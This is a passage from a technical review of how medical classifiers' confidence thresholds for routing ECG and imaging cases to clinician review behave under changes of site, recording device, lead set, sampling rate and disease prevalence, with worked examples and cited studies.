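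With a threshold of 0.95, calibration only keeps the error rate on accepted answers at or below 5%, and the clinic may have been counting on a lower rate. The source site in the example had an error rate of 2% because its accepted answers had a mean confidence of 0.98. At a calibrated target site where most accepted scores are just above 0.95, the error rate could be close to 5%.

The equation also does not restrict how many recordings pass the threshold. Suppose the classifier is calibrated at two sites and gives only two scores, 0.98 and 0.70. At one site 800 of 1,000 recordings get 0.98, and at the other only 400 of 1,000 do. Both sites have an accepted-case error of 2%, but the first sends 200 recordings for review and the second sends 600. The second site has as many reviews as the underconfident site in the table, but the reason is that its recordings are harder to classify. Recalibration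 would reduce reviews at the underconfident site but not at this one, where the scores are already calibrated.

A calibrated classifier can give every recording the same score, as Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay note in *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022). If that score were 0.90, the router would send everything to review at a threshold of 0.95 and accept everything at 0.85.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a study outside medicine, compares a model that sees 18 frames of a video with the same model restricted to six. At the same abstention setting, the error rate among accepted answers was almost identical (17.9% with 18 frames and 18.2% with six), but the share of questions accepted fell from 87.7% to 78.7%. The same drop in a clinic would raise the routing rate from 12.3% to 21.3%, an increase of nearly three quarters.

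### Good ranking alone secures neither

Suppose a classifier scores every right answer above every wrong one, and a new recorder doubles the classifier's raw outputs. With two labels, doubling keeps the recordings in the same order, so the ranking is still perfect. But an answer that used to score 0.88 now scores 0.98, and a threshold of 0.95 now accepts everything that would have scored above 0.81 at the source site. Any wrong answers that used to score between 0.81 and 0.95 now pass too.

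Ranking determines whether a different threshold could repair the damage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares routers with an ideal one that accepts all correct answers before any wrong ones. If the classifier has overall accuracy $a$ and the router accepts a share $c$ of cases, the ideal router's accuracy on accepted cases is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$.

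Suppose the classifier at the overconfident site labels 880 of the 1,000 recordings correctly. A router that accepts 900 recordings must then accept at least 20 errors, even with perfect ranking. The site's router accepted 72. The other 52 errors are due to ranking, because the router sent 52 correct answers to review in their place. A stricter threshold removes errors efficiently only if the errors have lower confidence scores than most of the correct answers.

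Recalibration does not help with this. If it changes the scores but not their order, the 800 most confident recordings stay the same. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. They used temperature scaling, a common method that divides all raw outputs by one constant, which can change the order slightly when there are more than two labels. Temperature scaling improved ECE for all three networks they tried but left the distance from the ideal router largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because it changes which cases get high scores.

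They also tested routers on shifted data, including distorted photographs and a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system. The routers fell further from the ideal as the shift became more severe, and they describe the resulting classifiers as confidently wrong. These experiments used images, but they suggest that a new site can damage the ranking as well as the scale of the scores.

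### What a low ECE can hide

Common diagnoses dominate the ECE. Suppose a classifier labels 970 of 1,000 recordings "normal" with a confidence of 0.97, and 951 of these labels are right. It labels the other 30 "ventricular tachycardia", a dangerous fast rhythm, with a confidence of 0.96, and only 18 are right. All 1,000 predictions fall in the top bin, where the mean confidence is 0.9697 and the accuracy is 0.969. The ECE is therefore 0.0007, close to perfect.

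A router with a threshold of 0.95 accepts all of these answers, including the 12 false alarms among the 30 reports of ventricular tachycardia. The missed cases could be worse than the false alarms, because no clinician will look at those recordings. If the 19 people with a wrong "normal" result all have ventricular tachycardia, the system has missed 19 of the 37 people who have it.

Part of the problem is that slight underconfidence on normal recordings cancels out strong overconfidence on the rare ones. Calculating the gap for each label separately prevents this, but the weighted average is still only 0.021 because the rare label has 3% of the weight. Fisch and colleagues mention stricter definitions that require calibration within each predicted label or each subgroup of patients. Applying them would reveal the gap of 0.36 for ventricular tachycardia, but the estimate would be imprecise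 because, with 18 correct answers out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 42% to 75%.

Small errors in confidence matter more when the threshold is near 0.99. A calibrated classifier is wrong on 1% of the answers it scores at 0.99. If the true accuracy of those answers is 0.97, the error rate triples to 3%, even though a gap of 0.02 would look excellent as an expected calibration error (ECE). At a score of 0.70, the same gap would raise the error rate only from 30% to 32%.

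The routing rate can be just as sensitive. With two labels, a confidence of 0.99 means that the raw outputs differ by 4.6. If a new recorder shrinks all such differences by 10%, a recording needs a difference of 5.1 on the old scale to pass, or an old score of 0.994. The threshold effectively rises by only 0.004, but networks often score a large share of their answers in this range. If 300 of 1,000 recordings used to score between 0.990 and 0.994, all 300 now go to review. A small change of scale in an ECG device could therefore shift the operating point, the sensitivity and specificity that the threshold produces. DeepArrhythmia's thresholds, between 0.981 and 0.994, are all in this sensitive region.

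Such thresholds are also hard to set. If the true error rate is 1%, a developer expects four errors among 400 validation recordings but could easily see two or six. The estimated error rate would then be 0.5% or 1.5%, even without a change of site.

### Referral on shifted retinal and chest images

*Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (Srivastava, Patel and colleagues, 2023), an older imaging study, shows what happens when ranking fails. The researchers trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in retinal photographs from the United States and tested them on photographs from India. They referred the images with the highest entropy and measured performance on the rest with the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one.

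Referring more of the uncertain American photographs generally improved the results on those that remained, as expected. On the Indian photographs, the AUC for the remaining images fell from 0.91 when the router referred half of the set to 0.82 when it referred 70%. The network had labelled some healthy eyes as diseased with very high confidence, in some cases higher than for any eye it correctly called healthy, so stricter referral removed correct answers and kept these errors.

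Srivastava and colleagues sent a chosen share of the target images onward instead of applying a frozen threshold, so the routing rate could not drift. A better threshold would not have helped, because the problem was how the scores ranked the images.

The drop in AUC overstates the failure for a router judged by its number of errors, because AUC gives healthy and diseased images equal weight as groups, however few of either the router accepts. Accuracy suffered less. It averaged 0.90 across all referral rates, compared with 0.86 when the network answered everything, so referral still helped on average. The confident false alarms are still a serious problem for the healthy people who receive them.

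Two remedies worked on both retinal and chest images. The first, split referral, ranks the "diseased" and "healthy" answers separately and refers the same share of each. On the retinal images, it raised the same network's average AUC over all referral rates from 0.87 to 0.96 and its average accuracy from 0.92 to 0.94. It does not change the network's probabilities, so the ECE stayed at 0.104. The second remedy used unlabelled images from the target site during training to discourage the network from relying on features that differ between the sites. This cut the retinal ECE to 0.039 and gave the best referral results.

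The chest X-ray test had a harder shift. Between 46% and 59% of the training labels were positive, compared with 2% to 12% in the target collection, and the labels in the two collections were derived from radiology reports in different ways. Referral did not work as expected for three of the five conditions, possibly in part because of noisy labels.

### A frozen threshold with no outside routing rate

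A much newer imaging study comes closer to the situation of a clinic that installs a finished router. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Cloud-Edge Cascade Triage via Variational Risk Minimization for Medical Imaging*, sort chest X-rays into urgent and non-urgent. A small model on a local computer answers first. If its confidence is too low or its entropy too high, the X-ray goes to a larger model in the cloud. (With only two labels, entropy depends entirely on confidence, so the two conditions amount to a single threshold.)

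Yang and colleagues set the thresholds on validation data so that about 20% of X-rays would go to the cloud, then kept those thresholds fixed. The table shows the AUC on the collection they trained on and the average AUC over four outside collections.

| System | AUC, in-domain | AUC, outside average | Sent to the cloud | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model only | 0.842 | 0.806 | 0% | 14 ms |
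| Cascade | 0.941 | 0.892 | 20.3% | 103 ms |
| Large model only | 0.962 | 0.915 | 100% | 450 ms |

The cascade closes about four fifths of the gap between the small and large models, both in-domain and on the outside collections. This is encouraging for overall discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the threshold transferred. Yang and colleagues report only one escalation rate, 20.3%, with no separate rates for the outside collections.

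The missing escalation rates matter because a router can maintain its AUC by sending more cases to the better model. If 40% of cases in the outside collections were escalated, the average delay would be about 188 milliseconds instead of 103. That may be acceptable when escalated cases go to a computer, but a clinician would have twice the work. Yang and colleagues also do not report the small model's error on the X-rays it kept, so it is unclear whether its accuracy on them held. Li and colleagues omitted the same information when they moved DeepArrhythmia between ECG datasets.

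### When errors and reviews rise together

A thyroid ultrasound study does report both quantities after a change of dataset. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to tell benign from malignant nodules. An image goes to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or their average probability is intermediate. Otherwise the system either recommends a biopsy or suggests that none is needed. The researchers froze the networks and thresholds and applied them to 614 images from another collection.

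| | Source collection | Outside collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations where the nodule was malignant | 95.1% | 62.4% |
| ECE | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Malignant images in the collection | 71.5% | 38.4% |

The invented example had either more errors or more reviews, but this system had both. It sent twice as large a share of images to radiologists, yet 83 of its 221 biopsy recommendations were for benign nodules. An increase in reviews therefore does not prove that the predictions a router accepts are more reliable. Sadib and colleagues also tried four other frozen policies, which sent 70% to 84% of the images to radiologists, and none had more than 77% of its biopsy recommendations correct.

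Part of the change comes from the lower share of malignant nodules. Based on the source counts, if only that share had changed and the system had treated benign and malignant images as before, it would have sent about 44% of images to radiologists, and about 83% of its biopsy recommendations would have been correct. But it actually sent 63% of images to radiologists, and only 62% of its biopsy recommendations were correct.

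The thresholds were also unstable within the source collection. Sadib and colleagues chose them five times, each time from 400 different images. The probability needed for a biopsy recommendation ranged from 0.55 to 0.92, and the share of test images sent to a radiologist ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%. Some of the difference between sites may therefore come from chance in the original choice of threshold. The two collections also differ in their sources and in how their makers outlined the nodules, and Sadib and colleagues could not separate these effects.

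## Changes of device, leads and sampling rate

When a clinic replaces its hospital ECG machine with a handheld recorder, its classifier receives a different signal even if the patients are the same. The recorder may use one lead instead of twelve, a different sampling rate and different filtering software. Each of these changes can raise or lower the classifier's scores, while the threshold stays at the value the developers set.

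### How a recorder changes the trace

The electrodes determine what a device can measure. *An integrated algorithm for single lead electrocardiogram signal analysis using deep learning* (Safdar, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) describes the handheld AliveCor recorder, which has two steel plates that the user touches with the fingers of each hand. This gives roughly lead I, the voltage between the two arms. The signal is weak, so the device adjusts its amplitude, reduces noise and filters it before showing the trace. A classifier therefore receives a signal that the manufacturer's device has already processed.

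Filters can remove medical information along with noise. A filter that suppresses slow drift can also distort the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave that cardiologists inspect for signs of a heart attack. A filter that suppresses fast interference rounds off the QRS complex. A network trained on ECGs from one company's filters may treat either change as a sign of disease, or miss a real one.

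Amplitude depends on the electrodes, the amplifier and the patient's build. To remove these differences, *IKrNet* (Fall, Granese and colleagues, 2025), a study of drug effects on the ECG, puts every recording on a standard scale before it enters the network. This also removes information that helps with some diagnoses, since doctors recognise thickened heart muscle partly by its high voltages. Scaling by the largest value in the recording is also unreliable, because one spike twice as tall as the QRS complex halves the height of everything else.

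Holding a handheld recorder the wrong way round swaps the electrodes and reverses the polarity of lead I, so the P wave and the QRS complex point down instead of up. The time between beats stays the same, so a classifier that relies on rhythm may still work, but one that relies on the shape of the beats may not. Safdar and colleagues included inverted leads among the variations they studied.

Recording length matters when a network accepts only a fixed number of seconds. A 30-second handheld recording must be split into three pieces for a ten-second network, and someone must choose how to combine the three scores. Suppose each piece of a healthy recording has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and one alarm is enough to flag the whole recording. If the pieces were independent, the recording would have a 27% chance of being flagged. Pieces from the same person resemble each other, so the real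 figure would be lower, but still above the 10% that the developer measured on ten-second recordings.

### Filling eleven missing leads with zeros

Missing leads cause a more basic problem, because most twelve-lead networks cannot run without all twelve inputs. When only one lead is recorded, the usual solution is to put it in its normal place and fill the other eleven with zeros. The input then resembles a twelve-lead recording in which only one electrode pair worked and the other eleven leads were flat.

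To see how this can change a score, suppose a simplified network's raw output for atrial fibrillation is a constant 2 plus a contribution from each lead. Each lead contributes −0.5 in a normal recording and +0.25 in a recording with atrial fibrillation.

| Recording | Raw number, 12 leads | Score, 12 leads | Raw number, 1 lead | Score, 1 lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | −4 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
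| Atrial fibrillation | 5 | 0.99 | 2.25 | 0.90 |

With twelve leads, a threshold of 0.5 easily separates the two recordings. With one lead, both scores are above 0.5, so the network reports atrial fibrillation in a healthy person. The sick patient still has the higher score, and a new threshold of 0.86 would separate the recordings again. The same thing can happen in real networks, although they are not simple sums, when most of the evidence against a diagnosis disappears and the learned constant remains.

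Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices*, measured how much performance twelve-lead networks lose when leads are missing. They tested eight foundation models, which are networks that first learn general patterns from a very large dataset and are then trained further for particular tasks. Seven were already published, including HuBERT-ECG, which some of the same researchers had built, and the eighth, RELAY, was new. The researchers trained each model further on complete twelve-lead recordings, then removed leads from the test recordings without retraining the models.

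The tests covered 24 sets of yes-or-no labels and five sets of continuous measurements, from 13 datasets. With all twelve leads, the seven published models had average AUCs between 86.0% and 89.7% on the yes-or-no labels. Their averages fell by 19.9 to 32.4 percentage points with a single randomly chosen lead, and by 11.9 to 26.5 points with two.

Very little of this loss seems to come from missing medical information, at least for rhythm. A doctor can usually read the rhythm from one good lead, yet with one random lead the published models lost about as much on the rhythm labels (27.6 points) as on the others (27.1 points). Coppola and colleagues also cite a 2021 PhysioNet competition in which entrants knew beforehand which leads would be available and trained their models for them. Scores changed by less than 2% between the twelve-lead and two-lead tests. The competition covered only 30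 conditions that doctors define by the ECG, so its results do not show that two leads are enough for everything. But they suggest that an unexpected change of leads reduces performance far more than having few leads does.

RELAY avoids the zeros. It cuts each recorded lead into short overlapping segments and links them into a graph, a network of connected points. A one-lead recording produces a smaller graph, and the model does not need a label for which lead it is. It was first trained on 9.2 million ECGs, with one to twelve leads chosen at random from each. With one random lead, its average AUC fell by 13.0 points, compared with 19.9 for the best of the other models.

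RELAY also differs from the other models in its training data, size and design, so this comparison alone cannot show why it did better. Coppola and colleagues therefore trained three versions of RELAY that differed only in how they handled leads, and tested them on recordings with six rhythm and conduction diagnoses. With all twelve leads, the three versions scored within 0.2 points of each other. With fewer leads, a version that used zeros in both training and testing scored 5.6 to 6.4 points lower than one that left the missing leads out. Using zeros only in training lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.2 points, so most of the loss comes from using them in testing.

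This is good evidence about RELAY, but other network designs may respond differently. The evidence is also limited to ranking, since AUC does not depend on the threshold. Coppola and colleagues then used recordings from real devices to study thresholds.

### Twelve-lead thresholds on a handheld recorder

All eight models were trained to recognise the 71 ECG statements in PTB-XL from twelve leads, then applied unchanged to CinC 2017, recorded with a handheld device, and Icentia11k, recorded with a chest patch. The CinC 2017 test used 758 recordings with atrial fibrillation and 5,076 with normal rhythm. Averaged over these two labels, the AUC ranged from 41.3% to 80.8% for the published models and was 87.6% for RELAY. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

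They also set a threshold for each model on 2,183 twelve-lead PTB-XL recordings, so that 90% of people without atrial fibrillation would test negative. They kept this threshold for the handheld recordings, as a clinic would if it had no labelled recordings from its new device. They set a second threshold on the same PTB-XL recordings, giving the models only lead I.

The table shows the results for atrial fibrillation. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a classifier that gives every recording the same answer scores 50%.

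| Model | Balanced accuracy, PTB-XL, 12 leads | Sensitivity / specificity, CinC 2017, 12-lead threshold | Sensitivity / specificity, CinC 2017, lead-I threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECGFounder | 94.0% | 100.0% / 0.9% | 65.3% / 75.7% |
| ECG-JEPA | 94.1% | 100.0% / 0.0% | 78.9% / 81.0% |
| MERL | 92.1% | 97.2% / 3.4% | 33.9% / 82.1% |
| ECG-CPC | 93.2% | 98.4% / 1.7% | 8.8% / 98.0% |
| HuBERT-ECG | 92.7% | 3.6% / 95.6% | 5.7% / 93.2% |
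| RELAY | 93.2% | 98.7% / 41.4% | 97.6% / 49.8% |

The models performed almost equally well on PTB-XL. On the handheld recordings, four of them reported atrial fibrillation in nearly everyone, while HuBERT-ECG, ST-MEM and ECGFM-KED (the last two are not in the table) each found at most 11% of the cases. The PTB-XL results did not indicate which way each model would fail.

RELAY had the highest balanced accuracy with the twelve-lead threshold, but its operating point also moved a long way, with specificity falling from 90.9% on PTB-XL to 41.4%. It would have raised about 2,970 false alarms among the 5,076 people with normal rhythm, whereas the threshold was meant to allow about 510.

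### ECG-JEPA's ranking survived and its threshold did not

ECG-JEPA is the clearest case. Its AUC for atrial fibrillation on the handheld recordings was 87.6%, the highest of all eight models and slightly above RELAY's 86.1%, so it ranked a person with atrial fibrillation above one with normal rhythm about seven times out of eight. But its balanced accuracy with the twelve-lead threshold was about 50%, because nearly every recording scored above that threshold.

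With the threshold from lead I, the network's balanced accuracy rose to 79.9%, although the network and its output scores were unchanged. The threshold came from hospital recordings and required no labelled data from the handheld device. A developer who knows which lead a new device records could do the same before shipping it.

After the repair, ECG-JEPA found 598 of the 758 cases, but it also raised about 960 false alarms, so more than 60% of its positive results were wrong. Coppola and colleagues had set the threshold for 90% specificity, but the model reached 81.0%. The two collections differ in electrodes, filters, noise and patients, any of which could explain the remaining gap.

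RELAY handles missing leads better than ECG-JEPA, but something else about the handheld recordings raised its scores for atrial fibrillation. Its lead-I threshold raised specificity only from 41.4% to 49.8%, so the missing leads don't explain about 40 points of the loss. A developer who simulates a new device by deleting leads from hospital recordings would have missed most of RELAY's problem.

The lead-I threshold also failed for another label in ECG-JEPA itself, normal sinus rhythm (the regular rhythm of a healthy heart). It found only 18.1% of cases, with a balanced accuracy of 56.4%. RELAY's balanced accuracy for this label fell from 61.7% with the twelve-lead threshold to 57.3% with the lead-I threshold. Labels within one model can evidently shift by different amounts, so a developer who has corrected one threshold still has to check the others.

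### What a diagnostic threshold says about routing

The classifier reports atrial fibrillation when its score passes one of these thresholds. A separate routing threshold determines whether the clinic accepts that report without a review. Only 151 of the 2,183 recordings that Coppola and colleagues used to set the threshold showed atrial fibrillation, and for such a rare label the cut-off for a positive result may lie well below 0.5. A recording can therefore count as positive with a score too low to justify skipping the review.

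The result still matters for routing. Suppose a router accepts "no atrial fibrillation" only when the score is below a limit that is no higher than the diagnostic threshold. This is a mild assumption, because a higher limit would accept more than 90% of unaffected people at the source site. On CinC 2017, practically none of the people with normal rhythm had an ECG-JEPA score below the diagnostic threshold, so the router would accept "no atrial fibrillation" for almost none of them.

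How the router handles those 5,076 recordings depends on how far their scores have risen. If the scores are in the middle of the range, all of the recordings go to a clinician, and the clinic has to review at least 87% of the collection. If the scores are very high, the router accepts thousands of false reports of atrial fibrillation. Coppola and colleagues report how many recordings crossed the threshold but not by how much, so their figures don't show which would happen. In both cases, the clinic loses at least one of the three things it needs from a fixed threshold.

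HuBERT-ECG would put patients at more direct risk. It scored about 730 of the 758 people with atrial fibrillation below its diagnostic threshold, so a router could accept many of them as healthy. A better threshold would not help much, because the model's AUC for atrial fibrillation was 52.7%. ECG-JEPA needs a new threshold, whereas HuBERT-ECG needs new training or another way of handling the missing leads. A clinic could not tell which problem it has from a fall in accuracy alone.

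### Where to put a lead that has no name

The chest patch used to record Icentia11k has a lead that matches none of the standard twelve, so anyone using a twelve-lead model with it has to choose which input receives its signal. Coppola and colleagues tried each input in turn with the same 58,657 ten-second traces.

For ECGFounder, the average AUC over five rhythm and beat labels ranged from 51.6% to 73.9%, depending on the choice. For ST-MEM, which takes only the recorded lead but requires its name, the range was 50.0% to 82.0%. The operating point could vary even more. At its twelve-lead threshold, HuBERT-ECG's specificity for atrial fibrillation was 7.0% with one choice and 94.9% with another. A single configuration setting could therefore change the false-alarm rate among people without atrial fibrillation from about 93% to about 5%.

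RELAY needs no lead name, so its AUC was 81.5% whichever input the researchers chose. Its twelve-lead threshold for atrial fibrillation also worked better here than on the handheld recorder, with a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 72.9%. The same model and threshold can thus perform quite differently on two single-lead devices, so a clinic cannot assume that test results from one will hold for the other.

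No model detected premature atrial beats well on the patch. The AUC was at most 57.9%, and at 90% specificity no model found more than 17% of the windows containing them. These beats look much like normal ones and differ mainly in their timing and P wave. For these beats, the scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, so neither a new threshold nor a different choice of input would make automatic acceptance safe.

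### Training for the device in advance

If the developer knows the new device, they can train on the lead it records. Safdar and colleagues trained a network on lead I from hospital recordings and tested it on handheld recordings from CinC 2017, where it had an AUC of 0.81, a sensitivity of 76.6% and a specificity of 83.4%. They also report an accuracy of over 82%, but that is weak evidence of performance on its own. Together with the sensitivity and specificity, it implies that at most about a fifth of the test recordings were positive, so a program that called every recording normal would have been right about 79% of the time or more.

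Their training labels also change what the score means. There were too few recordings with atrial fibrillation, so they added recordings of other heart diseases from PTB-XL to bring that class up to about 10,000. A high score may mean only that the ECG looks abnormal. A clinic that read the score as the probability of atrial fibrillation would be wrong even on the original hospital machine.

Training on recordings from the device itself may help more than training on the matching lead from hospital ECGs. *From clinic to couch* (Jabareen, 2026) compares resting hospital ECGs, long-term recordings and telemedical ECGs, which patients record at home with a few non-standard leads. Networks trained mostly on one kind often did worse on another. Giving telemedical recordings more weight in training raised accuracy on 1,000 such recordings, half of them with atrial fibrillation, from 91.7% to 94.8%,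 which would mean 52 errors instead of 83.

Jabareen also measured uncertainty with repeated dropout, the method Zhang and colleagues used for their router, and found that it rose when a network was given an unfamiliar kind of recording. This is useful because a router that uses this uncertainty would tend to send more of those recordings on. The router would also need the uncertainty to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but Jabareen does not report whether it was.

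### Reading a trace at the wrong sampling rate

The sampling rate matters because a network receives a list of voltages without their times. RELAY, for example, is designed for 100 measurements per second (100 Hz), and its first layer processes ten at a time. Those ten cover 100 milliseconds, about the length of a P wave or QRS complex. In an unconverted 250 Hz trace, ten measurements would cover only 40 milliseconds, a fragment of each wave.

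The error has a simple size. If the device records at $f_{\text{rec}}$ and the software assumes $f_{\text{read}}$, then

$$\text{apparent heart rate} = \text{true heart rate} \times \frac{f_{\text{read}}}{f_{\text{rec}}} \qquad \text{apparent duration} = \text{true duration} \times \frac{f_{\text{rec}}}{f_{\text{read}}}$$

If a patch records at 250 Hz but the software reads the file as 500 Hz, every interval appears half as long. At 70 beats a minute, the beats are about 214 samples apart. At 500 Hz, 214 samples last 0.43 seconds, so the heart rate appears to be 140 beats a minute. A 100-millisecond QRS complex appears to last 50 milliseconds. The table applies the same calculation to other pairs of rates.

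| Recorded at | Read as | 70 beats a minute looks like | A 100 ms QRS looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 Hz | 500 Hz | 140 | 50 ms |
| 128 Hz | 360 Hz | 197 | 36 ms |
| 300 Hz | 100 Hz | 23 | 300 ms |
| 360 Hz | 500 Hz | 97 | 72 ms |
| 257 Hz | 250 Hz | 68 | 103 ms |

The largest errors are the easiest to catch, because heart rates of 23 or 197 across a whole ward would look suspicious to anyone. The fourth row is more worrying, since 97 beats a minute and a QRS of 72 milliseconds both look normal. In that row, a ventricular beat with a wide QRS of 140 milliseconds would appear to have a QRS of 101, close to the normal range. The classifier might then call the beat normal with high confidence, and the trace would show no visible fault.

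A wrong sampling rate leaves some signs of disease intact. It stretches or compresses the whole trace, which does not change the ratios between beat intervals, so the irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation remains visible. The error may therefore affect some of a model's labels much more than others, as the missing leads did.

### Converting the rate correctly

The remedy is to resample the recording by calculating what the voltages would have been at the sampling rate the network was trained on. This keeps the heart rate and the length of each wave correct. Safdar and colleagues resampled the 300 Hz handheld recordings to 100 Hz to match their PTB-XL training data.

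Resampling to a lower rate loses some detail. A rate of 100 Hz can represent only frequencies below 50 Hz. Higher frequencies must be filtered out first, or they reappear as false lower ones. For instance, electrical interference at 60 Hz would appear as a 40 Hz ripple in a 100 Hz trace, and a network could treat it as part of a heartbeat. RELAY avoids this by removing everything above 47 Hz before resampling.

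For many diagnoses, a network trained on the reduced signal seems to need little more. RELAY uses 500 measurements per lead and had an average AUC of 88.0% with twelve leads. Of all eight models, ECG-CPC, which uses 600 measurements, had the best average, and ECGFM-KED, which uses 5,000, had the worst. The models cover different lengths of time and differ in too many other ways to show that sampling rate has no effect, but their results make it unlikely that a low rate in itself seriously harms performance when a model is trained and used at the same rate.

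Upsampling, as with PTB-XL's 500 Hz files, cannot add detail. A 180 Hz recording converted to 500 Hz has the right timing but contains no frequencies above 90 Hz. Its QRS complexes may therefore be smoother than those in the true 500 Hz recordings a network was trained on.

To prepare their network for changes in sampling rate, Fall and colleagues added resampled recordings to its training data. The original Holter recordings, sampled at 500 Hz, came from 990 healthy volunteers who took sotalol, a drug that delays the recovery of the ventricles after each beat. The network was trained to distinguish recordings made before the drug from those made after it. The researchers made two copies of each recording, reduced one to 180 Hz and the other to 250 Hz, and converted both back to 500 Hz. This tripled the larger training set from about 61,500 recordings to 184,600.

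The network also has four parallel branches that process stretches of the signal of different lengths. The first layer covers 125 measurements in the widest branch (250 milliseconds at 500 Hz) and 15 in the narrowest (30 milliseconds). The network can therefore use both slow features that survive the conversion and fast ones that do not.

This training imitates a device whose files are converted correctly, but not software that assumes the wrong sampling rate, because each copy keeps its true timing. A real 180 Hz recorder would also have different electrodes and filters. Fall and colleagues define a robust network as one that is equally accurate at different stages of the experiment, such as at rest and after exercise. A network could meet that definition even if its confidence scores rose or fell between stages, so a router that uses those scores would need a further test.

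### DeepArrhythmia counts time in samples

The sampling rate affects several parts of DeepArrhythmia at once. Li and colleagues keep each dataset's own rate, so a ten-second segment has 3,600 measurements per lead at 360 Hz and 1,280 at 128 Hz. The peak detector reports each beat by its position in that list, so beat positions also depend on the rate. Only the picture of the trace shows ten seconds the same way at every rate. When the system moves to a dataset with a different rate, the picture may look like a normal rhythm while the numbers look like a much faster or slower one.

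The extra measurements have the same problem. One of them is the interval to the neighbouring beat, counted in samples. In the MIT-BIH segment with an early eighth beat, normal beats are about 290 samples apart and the early one comes after 236. A normal interval of 0.81 seconds is 293 samples at 360 Hz but 104 at 128 Hz. A model trained at 360 Hz would therefore treat every normal beat from the 128 Hz recorder as far too early.

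A second version of the interval, divided by the recording's average, does not have this problem. The early beat has a value of 0.83 at any sampling rate, apart from small rounding errors. After a change of rate, the model would therefore receive one measurement typical of a normal beat and another typical of an extremely early one.

Li and colleagues also describe a beat's shape with four points, each of which they look for in a fixed range of measurements: 0 to 40, 75 to 85, 95 to 105 and 150 to 180. The middle two ranges lie on either side of 90, which is presumably the peak of the QRS complex. If so, the ranges cover these times before or after the peak.

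| Range | At 360 Hz | At 128 Hz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 40 | 250 to 139 ms before | 703 to 391 ms before |
| 75 to 85 | 42 to 14 ms before | 117 to 39 ms before |
| 95 to 105 | 14 to 42 ms after | 39 to 117 ms after |
| 150 to 180 | 167 to 250 ms after | 469 to 703 ms after |

At 360 Hz, the first range falls around the P wave and the middle two on the flanks of the QRS complex. If the ranges stay the same at 128 Hz, the first lies well before the P wave and the last usually falls after the T wave. The tool would still return four numbers, but they would describe different parts of the heartbeat.

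A wrong sampling rate is a particular problem for routing. If it makes the first model uncertain, the router sends the segment to tools that make the same error. A clinician who looks at a trace with a correct time axis would avoid that error. When a new device causes the uncertainty, it is therefore safer to send the segment to a destination that interprets the signal independently than to one that shares the faulty input.

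Li and colleagues' results suggest that sampling rate was not the main reason why DeepArrhythmia transferred badly. The model was trained on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which is sampled at 360 Hz. It did far better on the Supraventricular Database (128 Hz) than on INCART (257 Hz), even though INCART's rate is much closer to the training rate. Normal beats make up about 87% to 88% of both target collections, so their share does not explain the gap. INCART has twelve leads instead of two, and its recorders and patients also differ.

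The extra measurements also helped on the 128 Hz database when the model had been trained on it. Badly placed ranges evidently do little harm if they are misplaced in the same way in training and in use. As with missing leads, the harm seems to come from a mismatch between the two.

Transfers between datasets cannot isolate the effect of sampling rate on routing. To test it directly, researchers could convert one set of recordings to several rates while keeping the model and threshold fixed. They could then compare the accepted-case error and routing rate for correctly converted files with those for files read at the wrong rate. The recordings and software needed for this test already exist.

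## Changes of patient population and disease prevalence

A classifier's confidence can stop matching its accuracy when the patients change, even if the clinic keeps the same recorder. When a classifier for atrial fibrillation moves from a cardiology ward to a screening programme, a simple formula can correct its scores for the lower prevalence. The formula cannot correct for changes in labelling or in the ECGs themselves, which may look different because the patients are younger or have fewer other illnesses.

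### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

Write $\pi_s$ for the share of recordings with atrial fibrillation (AF) at the source site and $\pi_t$ for the share at the target site. By Bayes' rule, the odds of atrial fibrillation given a trace $x$ at the source site are

$$\frac{P_s(\text{AF} \mid x)}{P_s(\text{no AF} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{AF})}{p(x \mid \text{no AF})} \times \frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s}$$

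The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often such a trace occurs in people with and without atrial fibrillation. If each diagnosis looks the same at both sites, this ratio stays the same and only the second factor, the prior odds, changes. The corrected odds are therefore

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}$$

Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.90 for atrial fibrillation after training on data in which half the recordings showed it. The classifier's odds are 9, and the prior odds in the training data are 1. At a prevalence of 2%, the target's prior odds are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying 9 by the ratio of the target's prior odds to the training data's gives new odds of 0.184, which is a probability of 0.16.

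Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose 9% of people with atrial fibrillation and 1% of people without it get this score. Among 10,000 people at the source site, 450 with the condition and 50 without it get the score, so 90% of those who get it have the condition. Among 10,000 people in the screening programme, 18 with the condition and 98 without it get the score, so 16% of those who get it have the condition.

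| Score for atrial fibrillation, trained at 50% | Corrected to 10% prevalence | Corrected to 2% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

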